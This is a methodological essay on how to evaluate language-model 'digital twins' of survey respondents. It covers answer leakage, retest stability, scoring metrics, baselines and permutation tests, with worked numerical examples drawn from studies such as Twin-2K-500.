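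New questions are the best protection. Peng and colleagues combined published experiments with unpublished and newly designed ones. A date cut-off like Jia and colleagues' keeps later answers out of the persona but not out of the model's training, since all three models they tested came out after the surveys being predicted. Restricting access also helps, but because Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlap with the test questions, a concern Peng and colleagues raised.

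**Answers already given in an interview.** Park and colleagues have since measured the overlap between their survey and their interview. They formed all 54,694 pairs of a survey question and an interview question, and had a language model flag pairs that asked for the same information. After checking by hand, they removed 24 survey questions. They removed two more after reviewing the model's uncertain cases, and another after a human coder went through 500 pairs. The 27 removed questions included religion, party identification and star sign, which could be worked out from the birthday given in the interview. Accuracy for the simulations built from interviews was 72.4% with these questions and 69.4% without them.

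This filter compares questions, but people often volunteer information. A participant who mentions "I've been on disability for about 17 years" has in effect answered a later question about whether they have a supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had a language model check 200 full transcripts for answers to the remaining 150 survey questions. On average, participants had stated their answers to 10.5% of the questions, and had stated or implied them for 41.4%. Stated answers were common for facts and behaviours (32%) but rare for political attitudes (2%) and for social and moral attitudes (1%). No participant stated how they would play any of the five economic games.

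Survey-based personas had the same weakness. The first filter had found no two General Social Survey questions that asked for the same information, but the person's other responses still contained the answer to 5.5% of the questions, mostly through closely linked pairs such as those about a spouse.

Whether an answer stated in the interview counts as leakage depends on the claim. Finding stated answers is useful for turning interviews into survey data, but it isn't evidence that the model can predict what someone thinks about a subject they have never mentioned. A researcher can score the stated, implied and unmentioned answers separately. On questions that the transcripts neither answered nor clearly implied, Park and colleagues still found accuracy 5 points higher with the interview than with demographics alone, so such leakage doesn't explain the whole benefit of the interviews.

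### Asking the same question twice

The four people from the first section rated their trust in strangers at 2, 3, 5 and 6, with deviations of −2, −1, +1 and +2. Suppose they answer again a few weeks later and give 3, 2, 6 and 5. The mean is still 4, and the deviations are now −1, −2, +2 and +1. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the average product of each person's two deviations estimates the variance of the stable signal:

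stable share = average product of the two deviations ÷ variance of the deviations = 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8

Now suppose the second answers had been 3, 6, 2 and 5. The average product would be 0, and so would the stable share. The first answers are identical in both cases, so a single round of answers can't reveal whether people have settled opinions or are answering almost at random. Collecting more people doesn't help. (Four people are enough to show the arithmetic, but far too few for a real estimate.)

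People may remember and repeat their earlier answers if the second round comes too soon, which makes them look more stable than they are. But if it comes too late, some will have changed their minds, and the calculation counts that change as noise. In Twin-2K-500 the interval was about four weeks for questions from the first wave, three for the second and two for the third. Park and colleagues waited two weeks for all questions, reasoning that few attitudes change in that time. On 108 of 131 comparable questions, their participants were more consistent than an earlier study had estimated from General Social Survey panels, whose waves are two years apart. With only two rounds, a researcher can't tell a real change of mind from noise. A third round would help, because someone who has really changed their mind should keep giving the new answer.

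The second round must also repeat the first exactly. Otherwise, the difference between a person's two answers would partly reflect the change in the question. Toubia and colleagues gave each participant the same version of every experiment both times.

Asking people the same questions again costs money, and some participants drop out. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave of Twin-2K-500, 82% completed all four waves, which took about two and a half hours in total. Park and colleagues kept 72% of the participants whom their recruitment firm counted as finishing the first round. People who come back may be more careful than those who drop out. If so, the retest overstates how consistent people are in general.

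### What Twin-2K-500 can support

Twin-2K-500 is well suited to testing whether a model can predict further survey answers from people it already has a long record of. It can also show how much of what the model misses is stable, but only for the kinds of question that wave 4 repeated. Participants took the personality and cognitive tests only once, so the dataset can't show how stable those answers are. Testing prediction in entirely new studies would require additional data like those of Peng and colleagues.

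The participants are Americans who volunteer for paid online studies. The quotas made them resemble the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, but not necessarily in how they answer surveys. LISS avoids some of this self-selection because it draws households at random. But Jia and colleagues tested only 500 people per task and, within each demographic group, gave priority to those who had answered the most questions, so their results also describe unusually diligent respondents.

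Most of the answers are also statements about what a person thinks or would do. Everyone who finished Twin-2K-500 received the same $37, so a participant could say she would buy a detergent or give away half of an imaginary sum without losing any money. Park and colleagues paid a bonus of up to $10 that depended on people's choices in the economic games, so those choices are better evidence of how people behave when money is involved. The stakes are still small compared with those when an agent negotiates somebody's rent or salary.

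## Choosing the score

After matching each prediction to the right person's answer, a researcher still has to summarize thousands of pairs in a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can reverse the conclusion. Digital twins did well when Toubia and colleagues measured their accuracy, but poorly when Peng and colleagues correlated their predictions with answers across people. Ahn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scores, because guessing close to a question's average answer improves accuracy but not correlation.

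So the most useful thing to know about a score is what it gives a predictor that makes the same guess for everyone.

### Exact agreement

exact agreement = predictions identical to the person's answer ÷ all predictions

If six of ten voters choose candidate A and four choose B, predicting A for all ten scores 60%. This score rises as the vote becomes more lopsided. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues found that random guessing matched 35% of answers, and always giving the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%. Simulations built from demographic facts alone reached 60.4%, only 1.1 percentage points higher, so little of their score depends on the person.

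Comparing a model's answers with each participant's choices does not by itself test whether the model can predict particular people. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used data from 60 Italian speakers to test whether five models shared human intuitions about made-up words. In one experiment, people had seen a real word and chosen which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. The researchers ran each model three times per item and compared its majority answer with every participant's choice. The best model agreed with 58.8% of the choices. This was a reasonable way to study which features of a word guide its interpretation, but the model gave all 60 people the same answer, so the score can't reflect knowledge of any of them. With one answer for everyone, the score also could not have exceeded about 71%, because the participants' choices had an average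 entropy (a measure of how evenly they split) of 0.867 bits per item, equivalent to a split of about 71 to 29.

Exact agreement suits options with no natural order, such as candidates or brands. On a rating scale, it ignores how close a guess was. If someone answered 7, guesses of 6 and 1 both count as misses.

### Accuracy on a scale

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ scale range)

This score gives credit for near misses, but useless predictions can still score far above 0. If people's answers are spread evenly over the scale, always guessing the lowest point scores 0.50, guessing at random scores 0.67, and always guessing the midpoint scores 0.75. Random answers scored 0.629 in the studies by Peng and colleagues. Useless predictions can score even higher when people's answers are clustered. If everyone sets a 0–100 slider between 40 and 60, guessing 50 for everyone scores at least 0.90.

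The constant guess that scores best is the median. Suppose five people answer 1, 1, 1, 2 and 7 on a scale from 1 to 7. Predicting the mean (2.4) for everyone scores 0.69, while predicting the median (1) scores 0.77. Something similar seems to have happened when Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demographic facts and other participants' choices in five economic games. In each game, the model gave every participant the same answer. Its average error was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the sample mean.

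Accuracy is the right score when the size of the error itself matters, as it does for software that offers a deposit on a tenant's behalf. A paper that reports accuracy should also give the score from always making the same guess.

### Correlation across questions

across-question correlation = correlation, over items, between one person's answers and the predictions for that person, then averaged over people

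In the tasting example, the mean predictor scored between 0.87 and 0.98 because everyone likes chocolate more than liver. The economic games of Park and colleagues show how misleading such scores can be with real data. Participants decided how much money to give away, send, return or contribute, and whether to cooperate. The across-question column gives the correlation between each person's five choices and the simulated ones. The across-person column shows whether the simulation predicted who would be more generous within each game.

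| Information given to the model | Across-question | Across-person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Short self-description | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Survey answers | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| *Participants' own choices two weeks later* | *0.90* | *0.44* |

The ranking reverses between the two scores, with the simulations given the least information about the person doing best across questions and worst across people. Park and colleagues explain that the across-question score depends largely on predicting which games elicit larger amounts, which is a difference between games rather than between people.

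Mixed scales make this worse. Suppose a woman answers 2 and 6 on two ratings from 1 to 7, and 70 on a slider from 0 to 100, and a model predicts 6, 2 and 50. The model reverses her two ratings, yet the correlation is 0.99 because the slider's numbers are so much larger. Converting every answer and prediction to a fraction of its scale changes the correlation to −0.94.

Knowing the item means is still an advantage when all answers are on one scale. Ahn and colleagues computed this correlation on such a scale for the twins of Peng and colleagues and got an average of 0.350. Using the average answer of the other participants as the prediction for everyone scored 0.415.

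Correlation also doesn't depend on whether the predictions are too high overall or too spread out. When Park and colleagues predicted five personality traits per person, simulations based on interviews and on survey answers had nearly the same across-question correlation, 0.83 and 0.82. But the average error was 0.57 for interviews and 0.49 for surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5. The interview simulations exaggerated the distance between a person's high and low traits and were further off on the person's overall level.

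The score, a correlation over questions, suits a task in which only one person's ordering of the options matters, such as choosing which of five products to show a customer. Even then, it is better to subtract the item means from the answers and predictions first, so that the score tests whether the model predicts how this customer's preferences differ from everyone else's. The score leaves out the person signal, because adding 1 point to all of a person's answers does not change the correlation.

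### Correlation across people

across-person correlation = correlation, over people, between the answers to one item and the predictions for it, then averaged over items

Publications use different names for the two directions. Zhang and Ma call the correlation across people "item-level correlation" and the correlation across questions "participant-profile correlation". Others write only "correlation", so readers have to check which one each paper used before comparing figures.

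The usual way to average correlations is Fisher's z. It stretches out values close to 1 or −1, where estimated correlations have a skewed distribution:

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

The researcher averages the z values and converts the result back to a correlation. For correlations of 0.10 and 0.80, the z values are 0.100 and 1.099, and their average of 0.599 converts back to 0.54. A plain average of the two correlations would be 0.45, so this method gives more weight to the items that a model predicts well.

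If a model predicts the same answer for everyone on an item, the correlation for that item is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Peng and colleagues count the correlation as 0 for such items. Leaving them out would inflate the score of a model that gives everyone the same answer on half the items and distinguishes people a little on the rest.

A model can still raise its score in one way without knowing anything about the person, because participants in many experiments see different versions of an item. Suppose two people see version X and answer 2 and 4, and two others see version Y and answer 4 and 6. If a model predicts 3 for those who saw X and 5 for those who saw Y, its predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the four answers, though it uses only the version each person saw. This is why twins with an empty persona still reached 0.080 in the studies by Peng and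 colleagues.

The remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each version, or to subtract each version's mean first. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives an example from a Twin-2K-500 experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice shifts people's answers. The twins closely reproduced the size of the human effect, but the correlation between twins and people was near zero once each version's mean was subtracted. In another experiment, on the tendency to weigh percentages more heavily than absolute numbers (proportion dominance), the twins had the strongest individual signal of any experiment in the benchmark, but the manipulation shifted their answers in the wrong direction.

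Across-person correlation is the natural choice for questions about who is more likely than others to buy, vote or agree, but it does not separate a person's habit of giving high answers from their view of the particular item.

### When accuracy and correlation disagree

Two people answer 2 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. One model predicts 3 and 3, and a second predicts 3 and 5. Each prediction misses by 1 point, so both models have an accuracy of 0.833. But only the second model puts the two people in the right order.

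The predictions 3 and 5 are also easier to correct. Anyone who learns that the true average is 3 can subtract 1 from both and get both answers right. Shifting the predictions 3 and 3 by the same amount can't reduce their average error.

Peng and colleagues found a real case of this in a study that asked people how much they felt a lack of control. With only demographic facts in the persona, the correlation across people was 0.105 and the accuracy was 0.892. With the full persona, the correlation rose to 0.555, but the accuracy rose only to 0.907. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line correction of the predictions could account for 1% of the variance in people's answers with the demographic persona and 31% with the full one. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that hundreds of extra answers about each person barely improved the predictions for this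 question.

Shrinking widely spread predictions towards the item mean can also improve accuracy without changing the correlation. Neither score measures whether the spread is realistic, so *Synthetic Personalities* also reports the standard deviation of the twins' answers divided by that of the human answers. This ratio is 0 for predictions of 3 and 3, and 1 for predictions of 3 and 5.

### De-meaned R²

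de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − human item mean) with (prediction − human item mean)]²

Ahn and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and compute a single correlation over every person-item pair. A predictor that gives everyone the same answer to an item scores 0, because people's deviations from the item's mean add up to zero and so can't correlate with a constant. Twins with an empty persona scored close to 0, at 0.10%.

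The researcher must decide which mean to subtract from the predictions. For example, two people, A and B, answer two items, and the model's predictions are 1 point too high on the first item and 1 point too low on the second.

| Item | Person | Answer | Prediction | Answer − human mean | Prediction − human mean | Prediction − model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
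| 1 | B | 4 | 5 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Centring the predictions on the human mean gives 50%, and centring them on the model's own mean gives 100%. The model predicts the difference between A and B exactly, but subtracting the human mean leaves its errors about the items in the predictions, where they act as noise. If the model were 1 point too high on both items, both versions would give 100%. Own-mean centring can therefore only raise the score. For Peng and colleagues' twins, it raised the score from 4.44% to 5.70%.

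A de-meaned R² of 5.70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.24. Peng and colleagues got almost the same figure, 0.232, by averaging across-person correlations for the same model and setting over a slightly different set of items. The two figures are close because both methods remove the model's errors about item means. Own-mean centring measures whether the model can identify who is above average. Human-mean centring is stricter and suits a model that must be used without human answers to correct its averages.

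De-meaned R² gives one figure for a whole dataset, which a researcher can compare directly with the share of the variance that is stable signal. Squaring removes the sign of the correlation, so the swap predictor would score 100%. The score also does not depend on the size of the predicted differences, so a model that predicted deviations of −0.1 and +0.1 where people's were −1 and +1 would still score 100%. Items on which people disagree widely carry more weight than items on which they nearly agree.

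### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa (κ) takes exact agreement and subtracts the agreement expected if predictions and answers were unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Of the ten voters in the earlier example, six chose A and four chose B. Predicting A for everyone gives an observed agreement of 0.60 and an expected agreement of 0.60, so κ is 0. If a model instead predicts six votes for A and four for B and gets eight people right, the observed agreement is 0.80 and the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. κ is then (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

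This works only when κ is computed separately for each question. Suppose 90% of people say yes to one question and 10% say yes to another, and a model gives everyone the majority answer to each. On each question, κ is 0. If a researcher pools the two questions, half of all answers are yes, the expected agreement falls to 0.50, and κ rises to 0.80. Computed per question, κ serves the same purpose for unordered options as the across-person correlation does for ratings. On 18 such questions, Park and colleagues report a κ of 0.55 for simulations built from interviews, and 0.70 for participants' own answers two weeks later.

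**Error consistency.** When questions have correct answers, a researcher can apply the same formula to whether each response was right or wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced this measure to find out whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. If the two have accuracies p and q, their expected agreement is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

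The correction for chance agreement matters most when both observers are usually right. Athreya and Malladi (2026) point out in *More Accurate, Less Human* that two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of trials. An observed agreement of 95% would then mean a κ of only 0.47. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks made errors much like one another's, but that their consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures whose shape suggested one object and whose texture suggested another.

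*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes several cases in which the measure fails. It is undefined if both sides are always right, and 0 if only one is. This is a practical problem for digital twins, because Peng and colleagues found that they tended to answer factual questions perfectly. Unequal accuracies also limit how high the measure can go. Suppose a person is right on 75% of problems and a model on 95%. They agree most often if the model fails only on problems that the person also fails. Agreement is then 80%, compared with 72.5% expected by chance, so κ can't exceed about 0.27.

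When both sides are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed consistency. Klein and colleagues recommend problems that people get right half the time, because κ then keeps this meaning whatever the model's accuracy. They also show that even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier comparison. Few participants will complete enough problems to estimate their own κ precisely.

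The larger difficulty in predicting particular people is that people tend to find the same problems hard. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and 90% of people solve each easy problem while 30% solve each hard one. A model that solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones has an average agreement with people of 0.80, an expected agreement of 0.50, and a κ of 0.60, even though it makes the same prediction for everyone.

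Many studies measure this kind of match. Athreya and Malladi scored 45 models against the share of ten observers who recognised each silhouette. In that form, κ is a rescaled covariance between the model's successes and how easy people find each item. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the observers, but only four matched the observers' consistency with one another, which averaged 0.489. Pairs of observers ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so a model can agree well with the panel and poorly with a given member. *HumanVQA* (2026), a test with questions about images, also uses a consensus. Its best models reached about 0.4, while a participant with unlimited viewing time agreed with the other participants at 0.51 to 0.63. To test individual fidelity, a researcher would need to simulate each person separately and show that each simulation shares that person's errors more than other people's.

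### Brier skill score

The remaining two scores use the probability a model gives to each option. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and what happened, counting the chosen option as 1 and the others as 0. Lower is better. The skill score compares it with a reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score)

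A forecast of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B has a Brier score of 0.32 for each A voter and 0.72 for each B voter, which averages 0.48 over the ten voters. If this forecast is the reference, a model that repeats it for everyone has a skill of 0. A model that gives 0.8 to each person's actual choice has a Brier score of 0.08 and a skill of 0.83.

A forecast's skill score depends on the reference it is compared with. If 90% of people choose one answer to a question and 10% choose the other, forecasting those shares for everyone scores 0.64 against a reference that gives each answer a 50% chance, and 0 against a reference that uses the shares themselves. Park and colleagues used the stricter reference, the distribution of the sample's answers to each item. For 200 participants, the model's skill was 0.03 when given demographics, 0.21 with interviews, and 0.28 with interviews and survey answers.

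The same results show why good calibration is weak evidence that a model can predict individual people's choices. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It can achieve this perfectly by giving everyone the same forecast, the population's shares. All three kinds of simulation were well calibrated, and the best calibrated was the one built from demographics, which had almost no skill.

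The Brier skill score is a good choice when a model can produce usable probabilities and the researcher wants to reward justified confidence. A single confident mistake has a limited effect on it, because the Brier score never exceeds 2.

### Negative log-likelihood

negative log-likelihood = −ln(probability the model gave to the response the person made), averaged over responses

Binz and colleagues use this score, which is measured in nats. Lower scores are better, and misplaced confidence is penalised heavily. The score becomes infinite if a model assigns a probability of 0 to something a person did.

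Much of the difference between two models can therefore come from how confident they are. Suppose 60% of choices are A and 40% are B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 for everyone scores

0.6 × −ln(0.6) + 0.4 × −ln(0.4) = 0.673 nats

A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 for everyone scores 1.85 nats. Neither model distinguishes one person from another, and both give A as the most likely answer, so both have an exact agreement of 60%.

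A forecast that is the same for everyone can score no better than 0.673 nats here, and the model achieves this by matching the population exactly. It would get the same score whether 60% of people always chose A and 40% always chose B, or every person chose A with 60% probability each time. The model has captured none of the differences between people in the first case, while in the second there are no differences to capture.

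A persona might bring the score below 0.673, which would show that people differ in predictable ways. But if it doesn't, the researcher can't tell whether the persona lacks the relevant facts or people choose at random. Repeated choices can tell these apart, provided the model is given a person's earlier choices before predicting the next. The table gives the average score on a second choice.

| Forecast for the second choice | Fixed preferences | Coin flips |
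|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for A, whatever the person chose before | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 for whatever the person chose before | 0.105 | 1.160 |

Using the earlier choice pays off greatly if people have fixed preferences and costs a lot if they flip coins.

In real experiments, a model given more of a person's history can score better without learning anything about that person. In a gambling task, earlier trials show which option has been paying out, and almost anyone would choose that option more often. If the score improves when the model is given the same person's choices from a different task, that is better evidence, because those choices contain no information about the payouts in this one.

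When Ahn and colleagues graded published studies, they counted likelihoods of human choices as tests of item means only. That is a sensible default when a study reports only an average likelihood. The score can support a stronger claim about individual people if the researcher also reports the score from using each item's choice shares as the prediction, and shows that the model predicts better with the right person's information than with someone else's.

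The table lists what a good result on each score can establish by itself, and what a predictor can get without knowing the person.

| Score | Level of match it can detect | Best result with the same guess for everyone | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | item level: the most common answer | share of people who gave that answer | unordered options |
| Accuracy, 1 − error ÷ range | item level: a typical answer | high if answers cluster | errors whose size matters |
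| Across-question correlation | item means | high if item means differ | one person's ordering of options, after subtracting item means |
| Across-person correlation, within each version of an item | individual: order, not level or spread | undefined, counted as 0 | who is higher than whom |
| De-meaned R² | individual: relative differences, not their size | 0 | one figure for a whole dataset |
| Cohen's κ, item by item | individual | 0 | unordered options |
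| Error consistency | item level: which problems are hard | above 0 if difficulty varies | tasks with correct answers |
| Brier skill score against each item's shares | individual | 0 | usable probabilities |
| Negative log-likelihood, one choice per person | distribution; individual only if better than the item's shares | score of the item's shares | probabilities of actual choices |
| Negative log-likelihood, given the person's earlier choices | individual, if the history reveals nothing else useful | score of the item's shares | repeated choices |

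## Setting the floor and the ceiling

Ahn and colleagues scored the Twin-2K-500 dataset's digital twins at 72.65 out of 100, using the accuracy measure from the dataset's original test. To judge whether this is good, a researcher needs a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what a predictor can score without information about the person, and the ceiling is what it could score with perfect information about the person's stable opinions.

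### Six floors

| Floor | What it uses | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | the list of response options | it has some idea of which answers are usual |
| The most common answer, for everyone | other people's answers to the item | it picks out some of the people who differ from the majority |
| The item mean, for everyone | other people's answers to the item | its predictions are closer than the average answer |
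| The same model with no persona | the question and the model's general knowledge | the persona helps, if only by indicating the population |
| The same model with demographics only | the above, plus facts such as age and education | the rest of the persona adds something |
| A regression trained on other people | the person's record and other people's answers to the item | it gets more from the record than a simple formula does |

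Each floor uses more information about the person than the last, but the scores don't always rise in that order. A model with no persona has to estimate the average person's answer, so it can easily score below the item mean.

Random answers are a very weak baseline. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that in the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, while the model reached 0.734 with no persona and 0.748 with the full one. The model therefore achieved 10.5 of its 11.9 percentage points of improvement over random guessing without any information about the person.

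The right floor for exact agreement is the score from predicting the most common answer for everyone, and for accuracy on a scale it is the score from predicting the median. To beat the most common answer, a model has to give different people different answers and be right often enough.

**The item-mean baseline** should leave out the answer it is predicting. Ahn and colleagues divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers from the averages of the other four. Leaving out one person at a time also works, but it can produce a misleading correlation in small samples. If four people rate their trust in strangers at 2, 3, 5 and 6, the average of the others is 4.67 for the person who answered 2 and 3.33 for the person who answered 6. The baseline's predictions have a correlation of −1 with the answers, although they contain no information about anyone's views. With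 thousands of participants, leaving one out barely changes the average.

**A model with no persona** shows how much of a score comes from the model's general knowledge. *Synthetic Personalities* tested this with digital twins of 500 participants in a large German household survey. One model's accuracy was 0.65 to 0.66 without personas and 0.706 to 0.762 with them.

However, some of that gain may not come from information about individuals. A persona also indicates that the respondent lives in Germany, which can improve the model's guess about the average answer. A researcher can check for this by giving the model another respondent's persona from the same survey.

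The floor for claims about rich personas is how well a model predicts from demographics alone. If a model given a two-hour interview predicts a person's choices no better than one given only age, sex, education and party, the interview has added nothing the researcher could measure.

**A regression** tests whether the model makes good use of the person's record. Ahn and colleagues used a ridge regression, a linear formula that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. For each item, they fitted it on four fifths of the participants, using demographics, personality scores, cognitive tests and economic preferences to predict deviations, and then predicted the deviations of the rest. The regression's de-meaned R² was 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, against 5.28% for the twins, and 9.00% against 4.44% in the studies by Peng and colleagues.

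The regression had an advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the same question, and the twins did not. But the result still shows that the Twin-2K-500 records hold at least 2.9 times as much information about people's deviations as the twins' predictions captured, so the predictions can't be weak only because the records lack relevant information.

### The item mean against four released models

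Ahn and colleagues compared the item-mean baseline with predictions from models that earlier researchers had released. Accuracy is out of 100.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with the full persona | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini with the full persona | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| American National Election Studies, four attitude questions | GPT-3 with a backstory | 75.3 | 76.6 |
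| SocSci210, 40 held-out experiments | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on 170 other experiments | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The baseline is more accurate in all four rows, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The datasets define accuracy differently, so only figures within a row are comparable. The gap also depends a little on how accuracy is averaged. The first row counts each item equally, and counting each answer equally instead narrows its gap from 1.11 points to 0.76.

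A model can be less accurate than the item mean and still have some information about individuals. In the first row, GPT-4.1's average prediction for an item differed from the actual average by 8.6 points out of 100, averaged across items. The item-mean baseline has almost no error of this kind.

But even perfect item means might not have been enough, because the model also exaggerated the differences between people relative to how well it could predict them. Let r be the across-person correlation and k the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the answers. If the model's item means are exactly right, its average squared error, as a multiple of the item mean's, is

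1 + k² − 2kr

This is below 1 only if k is less than 2r. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the median k was 0.63 and the correlation between deviations was about 0.24 after centring the predictions on the model's own item means. A model with those values has an error of 1.09, or 9% more than the item mean. Shrinking its predicted deviations until k is 0.24 would bring the error down to 0.94. (The accuracies in the table use absolute error, for which the arithmetic is less tidy.)

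Some versions of R² have the item-mean floor built in. If a researcher computes R² as 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of the mean, any predictor that does worse than the mean gets a negative score. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained regressions on simulated employees' questionnaires and tested them on real employees. The average R² was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for the human benchmark. A squared correlation can't show that a predictor did worse than the mean, because it is never negative.

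### The objection that the baseline has seen the answers

Jia and colleagues deliberately left out baselines of this kind, which they call "oracle references", because they wanted to predict a survey's results before anyone runs it, when there are no human answers to average. They instead compared their personas with a model that had no persona. On the core surveys of the Dutch panel, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without a persona, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers.

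Ahn and colleagues reply that their datasets contain the human answers, and that an average of those answers predicts individuals better than the models do.

The objection is right that a firm can't use an item mean for a question nobody has ever answered, and that a model that comes close to one may save it the cost of a survey. But the item mean also helps test whether a model can predict individuals, and for that it doesn't matter whether the firm would have it in practice. If a model scores 53.1% and the most common answer would have scored 55%, the model's score gives no evidence that it can predict individuals, even if the model is useful. Without the score for the most common answer, readers of Jia and colleagues' results can tell that personas helped, but not whether the predictions beat guessing that answer for everyone.

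The baseline also needs less human data than the word "oracle" suggests. If a researcher estimates the item mean from n people, the estimate's expected squared error for a new person is 1 + 1/n times that of the exact mean. The error is 2% higher with 50 people and 9% higher with 11, which is about the model's error in the calculation above. So a small pilot survey can provide a strong baseline in many of the situations where a firm might use twins.

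In many uses, other people's answers are already available. A researcher filling in missing responses has everyone else's responses to the same question, and a bank predicting which customers will accept an offer usually knows how many accepted the last one. In these cases, the item mean and the regression are both fair baselines for the model.

### Giving the predictions to other people

The reassignment test described earlier checks directly whether the predictions belong to the right people. For the twins of Peng and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues gave each participant's whole set of predictions to another participant in the same study, kept the human answers in place, and recalculated the de-meaned R². Over 10,000 repetitions, the score averaged 0.002% and never exceeded 0.036%, against 4.44% for the original arrangement. The p-value is 1/10,001 rather than zero because the researchers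 count the original arrangement as one of the possibilities. A small sample limits how low the p-value can go. With four participants, there are only 24 arrangements, so it can't fall below 1/24, or about 4%.

A tiny p-value shows that the predictions contain some information about the right person, but it may be very little. With 108,160 answers, even a very weak relation is easy to distinguish from chance.

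The information may also be about the person's group. If women give higher answers than men on some item and the model predicts this, the original predictions will score better than the reassigned ones, even if its predictions don't distinguish one woman from another. Reassigning predictions only among people of the same sex, age group and education would remove this advantage. If the original predictions still scored better, the model would have to be using information more specific than those three traits.

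When an experiment has several versions of an item, a model can score higher by predicting how answers differ between versions, even if it can't tell apart the people who saw the same one. This probably explains why even the twins with an empty persona scored 0.10%, higher than any of the 10,000 reassigned scores. Reassigning predictions only among people who saw the same version removes this advantage.

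### Counting people rather than answers

The 108,160 answers came from 1,728 people, about 63 each. Answers from the same person are not independent, because someone who tends to give high ratings will do so across many questions. Treating every answer as a separate observation therefore makes a result look more certain than it is.

The size of the problem depends on the person signal, which made up 13.4% of the variance in deviations in these studies. For an estimate of the overall average answer, the usual formula for clustered data multiplies the variance by

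1 + (63 − 1) × 0.134 = 9.3

The correct margin of error is about three times as wide as one that treats all 108,160 answers as independent. For this score, they give only as much precision as about 11,600 independent answers would. The factor is different for other scores.

A bootstrap clustered by person works for any score. The researcher draws 1,728 people at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each person's answers and predictions together. The researcher then recalculates the item means and the score, and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. Ahn and colleagues reported a retest correlation of 0.612 in Twin-2K-500, with an interval from 0.602 to 0.623 based on 2,000 draws.

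This interval shows how much the result might vary with other participants answering the same questions. It doesn't cover variation across questions, which can be much larger. Twin-2K-500 has thousands of participants but only 49 items suitable for this analysis, and the twins did far better on some kinds of question than on others. A claim about new questions needs an interval computed by also resampling the items or, better, whole studies.

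### How much of a deviation is predictable

The ceiling depends on how much of each person's deviation is stable. The response model used by Ahn and colleagues splits an answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

For the woman who rated her trust in strangers 2 points below the average, the last three parts might be −0.3, −1.2 and −0.5. Researchers can't observe these parts directly for one person, but they can use repeated answers from many people to estimate how much each part varies across the sample.

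The estimate uses three quantities, given here for Twin-2K-500 in squared points on a scale from 0 to 100:

- The variance of the deviations is 677. It includes all three parts.
- The covariance between a person's two answers to the same item, given on different occasions, is 414. Noise drops out because it doesn't recur, which leaves the person signal and the person-by-item signal.
- The covariance between a person's answers to different items on different occasions is 43. Only the person signal is common to both answers.

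The person-by-item signal is therefore 414 − 43 = 371, and the noise is 677 − 414 = 263. Dividing by 677 gives the shares reported earlier: 54.8% person-by-item signal, 6.4% person signal and 38.8% noise. Ahn and colleagues followed the same logic but estimated all the parts at once using restricted maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method. They also separated out shifts in a person's general level between the two occasions, such as a bad day that lowers every rating. These shifts made up only 1.3 of the 38.8 points of noise.

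The stable share varies between kinds of question:

| Questions in Twin-2K-500 | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 18.9% | 55.7% | 25.3% | 74.6% |
| Estimated public support for the same policies | 18.9% | 33.9% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| The other 29 items | 2.6% | 49.7% | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| All 49 items | 6.4% | 54.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |

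People are much more consistent when they say which policies they support than when they estimate how many others support them. A researcher who applied the ceiling from the first kind of question to the second would set it too high and count noise in people's answers as the model's error.

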